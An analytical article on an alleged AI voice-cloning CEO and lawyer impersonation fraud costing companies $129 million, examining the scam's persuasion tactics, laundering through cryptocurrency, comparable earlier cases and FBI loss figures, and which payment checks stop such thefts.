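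The handwritten script that Soall allegedly used to play a British lawyer was titled "Lawyer Call". Prosecutors said he used it "to make himself seem like a real attorney", according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. The script allegedly also included language meant to convince employees not to discuss the communications with colleagues, according to Bot Mutiny. The Jerusalem Post says the language was about not discussing the transaction, which is slightly narrower, since an employee who kept quiet about a deal could still mention an odd phone call. Both descriptions are paraphrases, and nobody has published the script itself.

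The coverage also leaves out where investigators found the script, who wrote it and which calls Soall allegedly used it in. The script could be strong evidence of a plan to pose as a lawyer, but prosecutors would need more evidence to connect it to a particular theft, such as a recording of the call or testimony from an employee who remembers the same phrases.

A handwritten script suggests that a person was speaking during these calls. Text-to-speech software needs typed words, whereas a person can read a handwritten page into a phone or voice conversion software. This is weak evidence, because the writer could have typed the lines later.

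It isn't clear why the lawyers were mainly British. Five of the six companies whose losses prosecutors list are headquartered in the United States, where an accounts employee is unlikely to know anyone at a London law office. A foreign lawyer would also make an unfamiliar accent or a foreign bank account less surprising. A simpler explanation may be that a British lawyer was the easiest part for Soall to play, since ABC News's article on the indictment lists his homes as Marbella and the United Kingdom.

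### Why a lawyer is persuasive

An accounts clerk who has never worked on an acquisition may assume that a lawyer knows how one should be done. The clerk doesn't report to the lawyer, but may worry that questioning the lawyer's instructions would delay the deal or cause a legal problem the clerk doesn't understand.

Lawyers also have ordinary reasons to talk about payments. In Britain, a buyer's solicitors often hold the purchase money in their firm's client account until the deal completes. In American deals, lawyers commonly help prepare a schedule of who will wire how much to whom. An employee who knew a little about acquisitions might therefore find it more natural to get bank details from a lawyer than from the chief executive.

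Real lawyers sometimes ask employees to keep quiet, too. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal communications from disclosure in court, can cover conversations between a company's lawyers and its ordinary employees. Lawyers who interview employees during internal investigations therefore often tell them to keep the conversation confidential. In a model warning published by an American Bar Association working group in 2009, the lawyer tells employees not to repeat the discussion even to other employees. Someone who had been through such an interview might find a similar request on the phone normal.

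Attorney-client privilege and a lawyer's duty of confidentiality don't justify cutting an employee off from the rest of the company. The privilege belongs to the company, and the duty binds the lawyer. A real lawyer for the company would have no good reason to stop an employee from asking the general counsel, its most senior in-house lawyer, whether the deal exists.

The false lawyer also seems to be a separate source. ABC News, citing the indictment, reports that the group impersonated lawyers to further persuade the employee that the transaction was real. The employee has heard about the deal from the supposed chief executive, and now a professional at another organisation apparently knows about it too. Because the employee contacts the lawyer, the conversation can even feel like the employee's own check on the deal.

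Looking the lawyer up online might not have exposed the fraud. Greig quotes U.S. Attorney Jamie McDonald as saying that the defendants used the technology "to impersonate real people", which could mean the executives, the lawyers or both. If the group used the names of real lawyers, an employee who searched for one would have found a genuine profile on a law firm's website, but that wouldn't show that the caller was that lawyer. The U.S. Department of Justice release lists "Seba Clarke" among Soall's aliases, but nothing in the coverage connects that name to the calls.

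### What the lawyer's confirmation is worth

A confirmation is good evidence only if an impostor would have trouble producing it.

Suppose that 100 employees at different companies have each spoken to someone who sounds like their chief executive and wants help with a secret deal. Twenty of the requests are genuine and 80 are false, so the odds that any one of them is genuine are 1 to 4. Each employee now asks someone to confirm the deal. If that person does, the employee should update the odds like this:

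odds after = odds before × P(confirmation if genuine) / P(confirmation if false)

One option is to call the general counsel on the number in the company's own directory. If the general counsel confirms 90% of genuine deals and mistakenly confirms 1% of false ones, a confirmation is 90 times as likely for a genuine deal as for a false one. It therefore raises the odds that the request is genuine from 1:4 to 90:4, a probability of about 96%.

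Another option is to call the lawyer on a number that the caller supplied. If the deal is genuine, we assume that the lawyer is too and confirms it 90% of the time. If the deal is false, the "lawyer" is part of the fraud and will always try to confirm it, but we assume that he gives himself away one time in five and so succeeds 80% of the time. A confirmation therefore multiplies the odds that the request is genuine by 90/80, or 1.125, which moves them from 1:4 to 1.125:4. The probability that the request is genuine rises only from 20% to about 22%.

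| Who confirms the deal | Genuine requests confirmed, out of 20 | False requests confirmed, out of 80 | Chance that a confirmed request is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| General counsel, reached through the company directory | 18 | 0.8 | 96% |
| Lawyer, reached through details from the caller | 18 | 64 | 22% |

Even the gain of two percentage points depends on the impostor's mistakes. If a better script reduced his failures to one in ten, a confirmation would be equally likely whether the deal was genuine or false, so it would provide no evidence. A second false lawyer would not help the employee either, because both lawyers would be working for the same people.

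The employee may wrongly treat the lawyer as an independent source and, in this example, be 96% confident that a request is genuine when it has a 78% chance of being false. The call to the supplied lawyer is equally weak evidence if the employee starts with more trust in the request. Someone who already thought the request was 90% likely to be genuine would be 91% sure after speaking to that lawyer, but 99.9% sure after hearing from the general counsel.

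An independent check with the general counsel would also be useful if it did not confirm the deal, because the chance that the deal was genuine would then fall from 20% to about 2.5%.

The employee could also check independently by calling the law firm's published number, but the answer might be harder to interpret. A real lawyer may refuse to tell an unknown caller whether a company is a client, let alone discuss a deal. The employee could mistake that refusal for a sign that the deal was real and very secret. Someone senior at the employee's own company can usually give a clearer answer.

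### How secrecy protects the story

The employee could have heard the demand for secrecy from both the false executive, who described the transaction as confidential, and the false lawyer, whose script allegedly discouraged talking with colleagues. In the failed October 2024 attempt that Edelson describes, the first message also mentioned a nondisclosure agreement.

An employee who asks nobody about a secret deal loses the chance that a colleague will recognise the fraud. Colleagues would not have been able to say whether the deal existed, but they might have recognised the fraud anyway, as a payments manager who had read about fake chief executives could. Suppose, again for illustration, that each colleague has a 30% chance of recognising it, independently of the others. If the employee asked three of them, there would be a 66% chance that at least one would recognise it.

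Even when a genuine deal is secret, an employee who joins it can normally find out who is working on the contract and the financing, and speak to them. In the fake one, the employee is supposed to speak only to the impostors.

Other fraudsters isolate their targets more forcefully. The FBI's public warning *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) describes callers who keep victims on the phone throughout the fraud, refuse to speak to anyone else, or urge victims not to tell family, friends, their bank or the police. In most of the complaints, the scammers accused the victim of committing a crime or being connected to one, and threatened arrest, prosecution or prison. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the FBI received nearly 61,000 complaints about scams of this general type, with losses of more than $1.6 billion, or roughly $26,000 per complaint.

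Those totals don't measure the effect of secrecy, because they include complaints in which the caller never demanded it. The victims were also in a different position. A person who fears arrest may obey out of panic, whereas an employee who seems to have joined an important deal may feel trusted, and has less reason to be frightened or to suspect the request for silence.

### Experiments on authority and isolation

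An experiment in American hospitals closely resembles the alleged lawyer's calls. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (Hofling et al., 1966), a "doctor" phoned 22 nurses who did not know him and asked each to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug, although the label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose and hospital policy did not allow such orders by phone. Twenty-one of them set out to give the drug, a harmless placebo, before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would not have given it. People may therefore misjudge how they would respond to a professional on the phone.

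Rank and Jacobson suspected that the nurses had complied partly because they didn't know the drug and couldn't talk to colleagues. In *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (1977), they ran a similar experiment with an excessive dose of Valium, which nurses knew well, and let the nurses consult one another. Only two of 18 were ready to give it. Because the researchers changed both conditions, their result doesn't isolate the effect of consultation. An employee in the alleged scheme would have had neither advantage, facing an unfamiliar type of transaction and instructions not to discuss it.

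Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments isolated the effect of other people more clearly. An experimenter ordered participants to give someone what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. With the experimenter in the room, 26 of 40 participants continued to the maximum. In *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (1965), Milgram reported that only four of 40 did so when two actors posing as fellow participants refused to go on. A colleague who openly objects can apparently make it much easier to refuse, even without providing new information.

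Another of Milgram's results suggests that a voice on the phone has limited power. In *Some Conditions of Obedience and Disobedience to Authority* (1965), only nine of 40 participants obeyed fully when the experimenter left the room and gave orders by phone. Some pretended to obey while giving weaker shocks than ordered. The nurses may have complied much more often because giving medicine on a doctor's orders was part of their job, just as making payments that others have approved is part of an accounts employee's job.

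More recent evidence comes from ordinary workplaces, although it concerns email. In *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace*, Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018) studied how about 62,000 employees responded to nine simulated phishing emails over six weeks. Employees were more likely to click a link when the email used cues of authority. With only nine emails, other differences between the messages could explain part of this result. Clicking a link also takes much less commitment than sending millions of dollars.

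The hospital experiments are probably the best guide to the alleged calls, but only a rough one. The samples were small, the experiments took place decades ago, and the nurses had to decide within minutes. An employee handling a supposed acquisition might have had hours or days to think, and might have had fraud training. The alleged scheme's success rate was also far below 21 in 22, since the group allegedly targeted thousands of companies and the great majority evidently didn't pay. But many of those targets may never have spoken to the false lawyer. The share of employees who paid after speaking to him would be a better measure of his influence, but nobody has published it.

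### Did the false lawyer need AI?

An employee is unlikely to know an outside lawyer's voice, so a human impostor who spoke confidently and knew some legal vocabulary could have been enough. Of the parts of the alleged deception that took place on calls, the lawyer's role could most easily have worked without AI.

The ABC News article on the indictment refers to the use of AI to impersonate the voices of lawyers as well as executives, but the press release is ambiguous about the lawyers. If the group did use AI for them, there are several possible reasons, all inferences.

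The most practical use of voice conversion may be to disguise the speaker. Someone who played lawyers in many frauds could use a different voice each time, making it harder for investigators to connect the calls. The same person could also play both the chief executive and the lawyer in one fraud without the employee noticing. Voice conversion keeps much of a speaker's accent and phrasing, so the disguise would be incomplete, but it might be good enough for a short call.

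The group may also have wanted the voice to match a real lawyer's public recordings. Partners at large firms often speak at conferences and on podcasts, so a suspicious employee could compare the voices, though few probably would. A good copy would be more useful if the company already used the law firm, because the employee or a colleague might have spoken to the lawyer before.

On a video call, the face could matter more than the voice, because law firms commonly publish photographs of their lawyers and an employee could compare the caller with the photograph. This would fit Greig's statement that the group used AI to look as well as sound like the lawyers. But an impostor could avoid the problem more easily by using the phone.

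Alternatively, the group may have used AI for the lawyers simply because it already had the software. Once someone had set it up to imitate chief executives, using it for another role would have taken little extra work. In that case, its use would be almost no evidence that it was necessary.

Recordings of the calls could help show which of these explanations is right. A close match to a real lawyer's voice would suggest that the group wanted the voice to hold up if a victim compared the two. If several lawyers with different names shared one artificial voice, the group more likely wanted to disguise the caller. If the voice was the caller's own, the group did not need AI to play the lawyer.

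## The companies that paid and where the money went

Companies allegedly lost more than $129 million by following instructions from fake lawyers. Prosecutors give exact losses for six of them, identifying each only by its type of business and headquarters location. ABC News lists all six in its article on the indictment.

| Company | Alleged loss | Share of $129 million |
|---|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 | 9.0% |
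| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 | 4.1% |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 | 3.7% |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 | 3.6% |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 | 2.3% |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 | 2.1% |
| All six | $31,943,796 | 24.8% |

The other $97 million or so has no public breakdown. McClallen, whose text closely follows the press release, introduces the six losses with the word "including", so they are examples prosecutors picked from a longer list.

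Three of the six companies are financial businesses, and they account for $18.9 million, or 59% of the listed losses. Although such companies should have strong payment controls, they employ many people who can send large sums, and a transfer of several million dollars stands out less at a bank than at most other businesses. Six hand-picked companies are too few to show which industries are most vulnerable. It is unclear whether the bank and the mutual fund company lost their own money or their customers'.

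None of the losses is a round number. The impostors may have chosen such amounts because the final bill for a real acquisition includes fees and adjustments, so $4,829,580 looks more realistic than $5 million. Alternatively, a loss may be the total of several payments, or prosecutors may have converted a payment from pounds or euros.

The companies could disclose more detail themselves, but not all of them have to. Companies listed in the United States must promptly report material cybersecurity incidents to the SEC, but a $5 million loss may not be material to a large company, and a fraudulent phone call without an intrusion into its systems may not meet the SEC's definition of an incident. Banks report suspected fraud to the US Treasury in confidential filings. The hospital systems may be the most likely to leave a public record. If they are non-profits that file Form 990, the standard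 tax return, they must report on it whether they discovered a significant diversion of assets, including theft by outsiders, and explain what happened. The threshold for a significant diversion is at most $250,000.

### How many companies paid

The six listed losses average about $5.3 million. If the unlisted losses had the same average, about 24 companies paid:

$129 million / $5.32 million ≈ 24

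The Associated Press story on ABC News describes "thousands" of targets. If that means at least 2,000, the 24 companies that paid were at most 1.2% of them. That is a little more than one successful fraud a month over the 20 months of the alleged conduct.

The average is the weakest part of this estimate and is probably too high. Prosecutors have reason to list large losses because they show the scale of a case, and investigators tend to put more work into large thefts. The UK company's loss also raises the average a lot. The other five average $4.1 million, and if the unlisted losses were that size, about 30 companies paid. But prosecutors may have chosen these six because the companies cooperated or the records were good, and some unlisted losses could be larger than any on the list.

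The table below keeps the six listed losses as they are and varies the average of the rest.

| Average unlisted loss | Companies that paid, including the six | Share of 2,000 targets | Share of 5,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11.6 million (the largest listed loss) | 14 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| $5.3 million (the listed average) | 24 | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| $2.7 million (the smallest listed loss) | 42 | 2.1% | 0.8% |
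| $1 million | 103 | 5.2% | 2.1% |

Dividing $129 million by the smallest listed loss gives 48 companies instead of 42, but that treats the five larger listed losses as equal to the smallest.

The estimate also assumes that the $129 million includes only money that companies sent. Prosecutors describe the money as stolen, which suggests that the total excludes attempts such as the $2.85 million transfer that the New York investment firm stopped. The estimate also assumes that prosecutors know about every company that paid, but they may not, since the FBI urged other possible victims to come forward, according to Greig. Any further victims would raise both the number of companies and the total.

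A success rate of around 1% could still have been very profitable. Across 2,000 targets, $129 million averages $64,500 for each company the group approached, including those that paid nothing. At that average, it could have been worth spending days on an attempt that would probably fail.

The rate is a poor measure of how persuasive the calls were. If only 100 of the 2,000 companies got as far as a call, for example, 24 payments would mean that about a quarter of the calls succeeded.

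### From company accounts to cryptocurrency

The employees allegedly wired the money to accounts in nine countries: Austria, China, Greece, Portugal, Singapore, Slovakia, Spain, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. NJTODAY.NEWS's *3 charged in $129 million scheme using AI to impersonate executives* (2026) and Bot Mutiny both give this list, citing prosecutors. The Jerusalem Post leaves out the United States and Greece, and Greig's shorter summary doesn't mention Singapore.

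Published reports don't link any of the six losses to a country, or say how many bank accounts were used or whose names were on them. The Jerusalem Post reports that "additional, unidentified co-conspirators" controlled the accounts, so the people who received the money may not have been the people who made the calls. Fraudsters often use accounts opened by shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, or by people who rent out their accounts.

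A transfer could have gone through even if the name on the payment did not match the name on the account. Under the commercial code adopted by American states, a bank receiving a wire can generally rely on the account number alone, unless it knows that the name and number belong to different people. An employee could therefore have entered the name of a law firm or a company supposedly involved in the deal, with an account number that belonged to someone else.

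Moving money through many countries makes it harder to follow. An investigator who traces a payment from Florida to Portugal and then to Singapore may need help from authorities in both countries, and each request takes time. Five of the nine countries also use the euro, and transfers between banks in the euro area can arrive within seconds.

After the wire transfers arrived, the group allegedly converted the money into cryptocurrency. An account holder typically does this by sending money to an exchange or a private broker and receiving cryptocurrency in a digital wallet. Anyone with the wallet's secret key can then send the funds to another wallet anywhere in the world without a bank's approval. The Associated Press, citing court documents, reports that the proceeds were "then distributed to the trio and others involved", but nobody has published how much each person received.

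Bitcoin and most other large cryptocurrencies record every transfer in a public ledger, which shows wallet addresses but not names. Investigators can follow the funds from one address to the next until they reach an exchange that has verified its customer's identity. Some launderers break this trail by using services that mix many people's funds or by swapping repeatedly between currencies. Companies that issue stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a steady value such as one dollar, can often freeze them, but nobody can freeze bitcoin in a private wallet. The public accounts don't include which currency the group used.

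Prosecutors allege that the conversion to cryptocurrency was meant to conceal the money's source, ownership and control, according to Bot Mutiny. The allegation closely follows the wording of the federal money laundering statute, which covers transactions designed to hide such facts about criminal proceeds. To convict a defendant of laundering on that basis, a jury would have to find that the defendant knew the money came from some kind of crime and that the transaction was designed to hide one of these facts. Buying cryptocurrency is legal, so evidence of the conversion alone would not be enough.

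### Hazan's alleged boasts

Hazan allegedly said that he had been laundering money since 1994 and had laundered more than $400 million in the previous three years alone, according to Edelson, who cites the indictment. Prosecutors say he also described himself as "number one all over the world" among professional money launderers.

Greig merges the first two claims, which makes the alleged pace look much slower. A total of $400 million averages $12.5 million a year over 32 years, but about $133 million a year over three.

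Even if Hazan said all this, it would be weak evidence of how much he laundered. Someone selling laundering services has a reason to exaggerate to potential customers, and someone who calls himself the best in the world may not give careful figures. He could also have counted the same money several times as it moved between accounts. His 2008 conviction in a New York federal court doesn't show how much he laundered either, because it was for conspiracy to commit bank fraud, which is a different offence.

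The $400 million is also about three times the amount that the group allegedly stole. If the figure were accurate, at least $271 million would have come from somewhere else, even if Hazan had laundered all of the $129 million. It would therefore be a mistake to add the two sums to get a total for this fraud.

Prosecutors may find the boasts more useful as evidence of what Hazan knew. Someone who describes himself as a money launderer will have trouble arguing that he thought the funds were legitimate. The strength of that evidence at trial would depend on whom he was talking to, when he said it, and whether the boasts were recorded or written down, none of which is public.

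### Why the first hours matter

A company that discovers the fraud quickly has some chance of getting its money back. In an international wire, the company's bank takes the money from the company's account and sends payment instructions to the recipient's bank, often through other banks. Once the recipient's bank accepts the payment, the sender can no longer cancel it on its own and can only ask for the money back and hope the recipient's bank freezes whatever is left in the account.

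The FBI works with banks and foreign authorities to freeze stolen funds through a procedure called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. For international wires, the procedure has traditionally required a transfer of at least $50,000, a formal recall request from the victim's bank, and a report within 72 hours. The FBI said that in 2024 it used the procedure on about $848 million in suspected fraudulent payments and secured holds on about $562 million, or 66%. That rate covers only cases in which the FBI attempted a freeze, and many victims report too late for one.

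The 72-hour limit is also much less generous than it sounds. Suppose that the people controlling an account move out half the remaining balance every 12 hours. If they start with $5.3 million, the amount left after *t* hours is:

$5.3 million × (1/2)^(*t*/12)

About $1.3 million would be left after one day and about $83,000 after three days. If launderers emptied the account in one transfer, there would be nothing left to freeze.

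The demand for secrecy would have helped the group here too. An employee who still believes in the deal has no reason to report a theft, and colleagues who have never heard of it wouldn't know to question the payment. The company might find out only when someone asks the real chief executive about the deal or reviews the bank statement, and by then the money could already be in cryptocurrency. The investment firm avoided this risk by stopping its payment before the money left.

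The company's own bank usually doesn't have to cover the loss, because American law generally protects a bank that carries out a payment its customer authorised, even if someone tricked the customer into authorising it. Some companies insure against this kind of fraud, but their policies often cover far less than the losses in this case.

It is not known whether any of the $129 million has been recovered, and Bot Mutiny notes that the press release doesn't address the question. The six listed losses may therefore be the amounts the companies sent, before subtracting anything that banks froze or insurers paid. Companies do sometimes recover part of the money. In 2015 the network equipment maker Ubiquiti disclosed that impostors had obtained $46.7 million from one of its subsidiaries and that it had recovered $8.1 million by then, about 17%.

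Investigators may still find some of the money. Spain's National Police and Britain's National Crime Agency helped the FBI with the case, according to NJTODAY.NEWS, and they may have obtained phones, computers or account records that lead to the money. If a court convicts the defendants of the fraud, federal law requires it to order them to repay the victims in full, even if they cannot afford to. How much the companies got back would depend on what the authorities could find and seize.

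## What AI added to an older kind of fraud

Fraudsters were already known by 2015 to combine a fake chief executive with a secret deal and a fake lawyer with the bank details. That August, the FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2015) warned companies about fraudsters who called or emailed as lawyers handling confidential or urgent matters, and who might press an employee to send money quickly or secretly. The FBI's later notice, *Business E-mail Compromise*, lists the method as "Business Executive and Attorney Impersonation".

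*FBI Warns About Business Email* (2015), a blog's reprint of an FBI article, describes an American company that had recently lost more than $737,000 this way. The company's accountant received an email that appeared to come from her chief executive, who was on holiday abroad, about an acquisition that had to close that day. Someone posing as a lawyer then emailed her a letter of authorisation with the chief executive's signature over the company seal, and she wired the money to a bank in China. The next day the real chief executive happened to call about something else, and she mentioned the payment. The address on the first email ended in ".co" instead of ".com", the signature was forged, and the seal seemed to come from the company's website. The article mentions no phone call from either impostor.

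### Fake presidents in France

In France, where the fraud is called *fraude au président*, businesses lost an estimated €465 million to it between 2010 and the middle of the decade, according to the BBC's *The 'bogus boss' email scam costing firms millions*. The article suggests that Gilbert Chikli, a French-Israeli fraudster, did much to popularize it there. In 2005 and 2006, Chikli took €7.9 million from more than 30 banks and companies by posing as company heads and secret service agents.

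The BBC also describes an attack on Etna Industrie, a 50-employee industrial equipment maker near Paris. One Friday morning, a caller told the company's accountant to expect an email from its president, Carole Gratzmuller, about a very confidential transaction, and to follow whatever instructions she gave. The email came from an address containing Gratzmuller's name. It said that Etna was buying a company in Cyprus and that a consultant working with a lawyer would phone to explain where to send the money.

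Between nine and ten o'clock, the accountant received about ten emails and three or four phone calls. "They didn't give her a moment to sit back," Gratzmuller told the BBC. Before noon she had authorised transfers of €500,000 to foreign accounts. Banks held up three, but one for €100,000 went through. Etna got that money back after French courts found the bank at fault, although the bank was appealing when the BBC published its story.

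The fraudsters used the phone several times, but in this account the false president only wrote. At a company of 50 people, the accountant would presumably have known Gratzmuller's voice, so a call from a false president would have been risky, and strangers made the calls instead. Voice cloning removes that restriction by letting fraudsters also speak as the person whose authority matters most.

Some fraudsters impersonated officials on video calls before AI. Prosecutors in a later French case said Chikli or an accomplice wore a custom-made silicone mask of Jean-Yves Le Drian, then the defence minister, and made video calls from a room decorated as a ministerial office. The callers asked for help freeing French hostages, and the scheme may have brought in about $90 million, according to the NZ Herald. DW reports that a Paris court sentenced Chikli to 11 years in prison. He had denied the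 charges.

Several companies lost more to emails than any of the six companies whose losses prosecutors list in the Manhattan case:

- In January 2016 an employee at FACC, an Austrian maker of aircraft parts, wired €50 million for a supposed acquisition after receiving an email in the chief executive's name. The company lost more than €42 million, according to Trend Micro's *Austrian Aeronautics Company Loses Over €42 Million to BEC Scam*.
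- The Dutch branch of the film company Pathé lost over €19 million in 2018 to someone posing by email as the head of its French parent, as Help Net Security's *BEC scammers stole €19m from film company Pathé* (2018) reports.
- The charity Caritas Luxembourg lost €61 million within five months in 2024. The story in Radio 100,7's *Episode 1 The Chief Financial Officer* starts with an email, followed two days later by a transfer to Spain.

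The Caritas loss alone is about half of the alleged $129 million. Fraudsters could easily have cloned a voice by 2024, so they may have used AI even though that account doesn't mention it. The two earlier cases are better evidence that a fraud of this size is possible without AI.

The old method still works. In November 2025 an employee of the French Alpine Club received an email in the president's name about an "extremely urgent" and confidential transaction, with contact details for a lawyer. The employee and the fraudster exchanged nearly 60 emails over two days, and the club lost €383,510. PisteHors' *French Alpine Club Loses More Than €380,000 in CEO Fraud Scam* (2025) describes the supposed lawyer as very convincing on the phone, but doesn't mention AI or a call from the false president.

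### Four cases with reported AI imitation

A case from January 2020 closely resembles the scheme alleged in Manhattan. A company's branch manager received a call from someone who sounded like a director at headquarters, and emails that seemed to come from that director. The caller said that the company was about to buy another business and that a lawyer would coordinate the purchase. The lawyer emailed a letter of authorisation from the director, and the manager sent $35 million to several accounts. Investigators in the United Arab Emirates concluded that the fraudsters had used "deep voice" technology and that at least 17 people were involved. Their account became public in 2021, when Forbes reported on a US court filing about the Emirates' request for help tracing roughly $400,000 of the money.

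The filing gives the investigators' conclusion but not their evidence. Voice conversion during a live call was much harder to do well in 2020 than it is now, and a good human mimic could also have sounded like the director.

In the best-known case, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message in January 2024 about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in the UK. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues, and afterwards made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25.6 million. Hong Kong police said that the other participants were fakes, which the fraudsters had apparently prepared from existing footage, and that there was little real interaction. The fraudsters may therefore not have needed software to replace a face live.

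In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that someone posing as Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, had sent one of the company's executives WhatsApp messages about a large acquisition and a nondisclosure agreement that a lawyer would send. The impostor then phoned, using a convincing imitation of Vigna's southern Italian accent, and said that the deal required a currency transaction. The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the voice and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up, and Ferrari lost nothing.

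In March 2025 the finance director of a multinational company in Singapore received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief financial officer and then joined a Zoom call with deepfakes of senior executives. The director sent about $499,000, but became suspicious when the fraudsters asked for another $1.4 million. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the whole payment.

| | Emirati investigation, 2020 | Arup, 2024 | Ferrari, 2024 | Singapore, 2025 |
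|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Phone and email | Message, then video call | WhatsApp, then phone | WhatsApp, then video call |
| Pretext | Acquisition | Secret transaction | Secret acquisition | Business restructuring |
| Sum | $35 million | $25.6 million | None lost | $499,000, later recovered |
| How it came to light | Not public | Employee checked with head office | Personal question during the call | Second request for money |
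| Evidence of AI | Investigators' conclusion, no published analysis | Police findings and company confirmation | Executive's impression, reported through unnamed sources | Police findings |

The evidence that AI was used is strongest in the Arup and Singapore cases, but nobody has published a recording or forensic analysis in any of the four cases. An employee's belief that a voice was synthetic is fairly weak evidence, especially after the fraud has come to light. It is also less embarrassing to blame a perfect deepfake than to admit to not checking.

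All four impostors told some version of the old story about confidential business. Because these cases combine AI with a good pretext, it is hard to say how much either contributed.

### The alleged losses beside the FBI's figures

The alleged scheme's $129 million over 20 months averages about $77 million a year. That is about 2.5% of the $3.05 billion in business email compromise losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, according to the bureau's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

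This compares only size, and it would be wrong to call the scheme 2.5% of the FBI's total. The FBI counts losses reported in one calendar year, mostly from the United States, while prosecutors' total covers parts of three years and includes foreign companies, some of which may never have complained to the FBI. The FBI's category also includes false supplier invoices and fraud against individual home buyers, which helps explain why its average reported loss was only about $123,000, while the six losses that prosecutors list average 43 times as much.

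The FBI also counts complaints that mention AI:

| Complaints in 2025 | Number | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All business email compromise | 24,768 | $3,046.6 million | $123,000 |
| Business email compromise that mentions AI | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,000 |
| All crimes that mention AI | 22,364 | $893.3 million | $40,000 |

AI appears in about 0.5% of the complaints about business email compromise and 1% of the losses. At its average pace, the alleged scheme would have taken more than two and a half times as much in 2025 as the $30 million the FBI counted for all AI-related business email compromise. Some of the companies that paid may be missing from that count because they were abroad or contacted an FBI field office directly. Others may have filed complaints without mentioning AI because they never suspected it. The true figure is probably far higher than $30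 million.

The FBI applies the label when the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so the count can miss victims of a good clone, who may have no reason to mention AI. The count can also overstate the role of deepfakes. Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million, and some of those victims may have mentioned AI because the fraudster was selling a fake AI trading system.

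The higher average loss in AI-related cases is also weak evidence. With only 135 complaints, a few large thefts could produce the difference, and fraudsters may put more effort into richer targets. There is also no trend to examine, because the FBI didn't use the label in its 2023 and 2024 figures.

Total losses from business email compromise were $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025. They rose by only 3% over those two years, while all losses reported to the center grew by 67%. If cheap voice cloning had made this type of fraud much more profitable, losses would probably have risen more. But CEO fraud is only part of the category, and better payment controls could have hidden an increase in the danger from AI.

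### Did AI make the difference?

One reading is that AI made the scheme work by defeating the old advice to telephone and check, because a cloned voice can make the call itself part of the fraud. Arup is the best example, because the employee was already suspicious and the video call apparently overcame that suspicion. The same effect is plausible for phone calls, since listeners in experiments accepted most cloned voices as the real person.

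AI also helps with scale. A talented mimic might learn to imitate one chief executive, but a group that approaches thousands of companies needs many voices, male and female, in a range of accents. Software can create a new one from public recordings in minutes. This may be AI's most important contribution to the alleged scheme, if the group really did prepare calls for many companies.

On the other reading, the fraud succeeded mainly because of the pretext and weak payment controls. Fraudsters took tens of millions of euros from FACC and Pathé years before voice cloning was cheap, and the French Alpine Club paid in 2025 without any reported call from its supposed president. The New York investment firm nearly paid in October 2024, also without one. The companies that paid also let millions of dollars go to an account they had presumably never used.

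In 2015 the FBI was already telling companies not just to confirm transfers by phone, but to use "previously known numbers, not the numbers provided in the e-mail request". A cloned voice defeats the informal habit of trusting a familiar voice rather than the FBI's safeguard. Many employees probably relied on that habit more than on the written rule.

The two readings are compatible. Suppose 60% of the thefts would have failed without a cloned voice, and 90% would have failed if the company had required a call-back check. Both figures could be true, because many of the thefts would have depended on both the voice and the missing check. Dividing the $129 million into a share caused by AI and a share caused by poor controls therefore makes little sense.

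For now, the second reading is the better supported explanation of why such thefts are possible at all. The first may still explain why particular employees paid, or why one group could deceive so many companies, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

The group's own records could. If investigators know which employees received a cloned call and which paid, they could compare the payment rate with a call, *p*₁, to the rate without one, *p*₀. The share of payments after a call that would not have happened without it is:

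(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

Suppose 40 employees took a call and 10 of them paid, while 200 received only an email and 10 of those paid. The rates are 25% and 5%, so AI seems to account for 80% of the payments that followed a call. But an employee who takes a call has usually answered an email first, so it is fairer to compare the 40 with only those who answered the email. If 50 of the 200 answered, including all 10 who paid, their rate is 20%, and the share attributable to AI falls to 20%. Even this comparison could be misleading if the group reserved its calls for the employees who seemed most doubtful, or for those who seemed most likely to pay.

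Testimony that an employee refused to pay until the supposed chief executive called would support the first reading, as would evidence that the employee knew the executive's voice well. If the employee had agreed to everything before the call, or had never heard the executive speak, the clone probably mattered less. It would also help to know whether the payments broke the companies' own rules, and whether the group had run the same scheme successfully before it started using AI.

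### Which checks stopped payments

Banks stopped most of the money in the Etna case, and the FBI noted in 2015 that some banks were holding international wires longer to verify them. A bank can also recognise an account from an earlier fraud. In April 2025 a city government office in Oregon wired more than $6 million to fraudsters, but the receiving bank had frozen the account a month earlier over another theft. It alerted the city's bank, which recalled the payment, according to the FBI.

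That worked because the fraudsters reused an account. A new account has no history that could raise suspicion, and a bank that phones the customer may reach the employee who believes the deal is real. The chance of recovering the money falls once it has left the customer's account. In 2025, the FBI froze 58% of the money at stake in the cases where it used its procedure for freezing stolen funds, down from 66% a year earlier.

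Requiring a second person to approve payments is a more direct defence, because the fraudsters then have to deceive two people. The New York investment firm's operations department stopped the October 2024 payment after another employee had authorised it. The French Alpine Club had no such rule until after its loss, when it began requiring a second electronic signature for every transfer.

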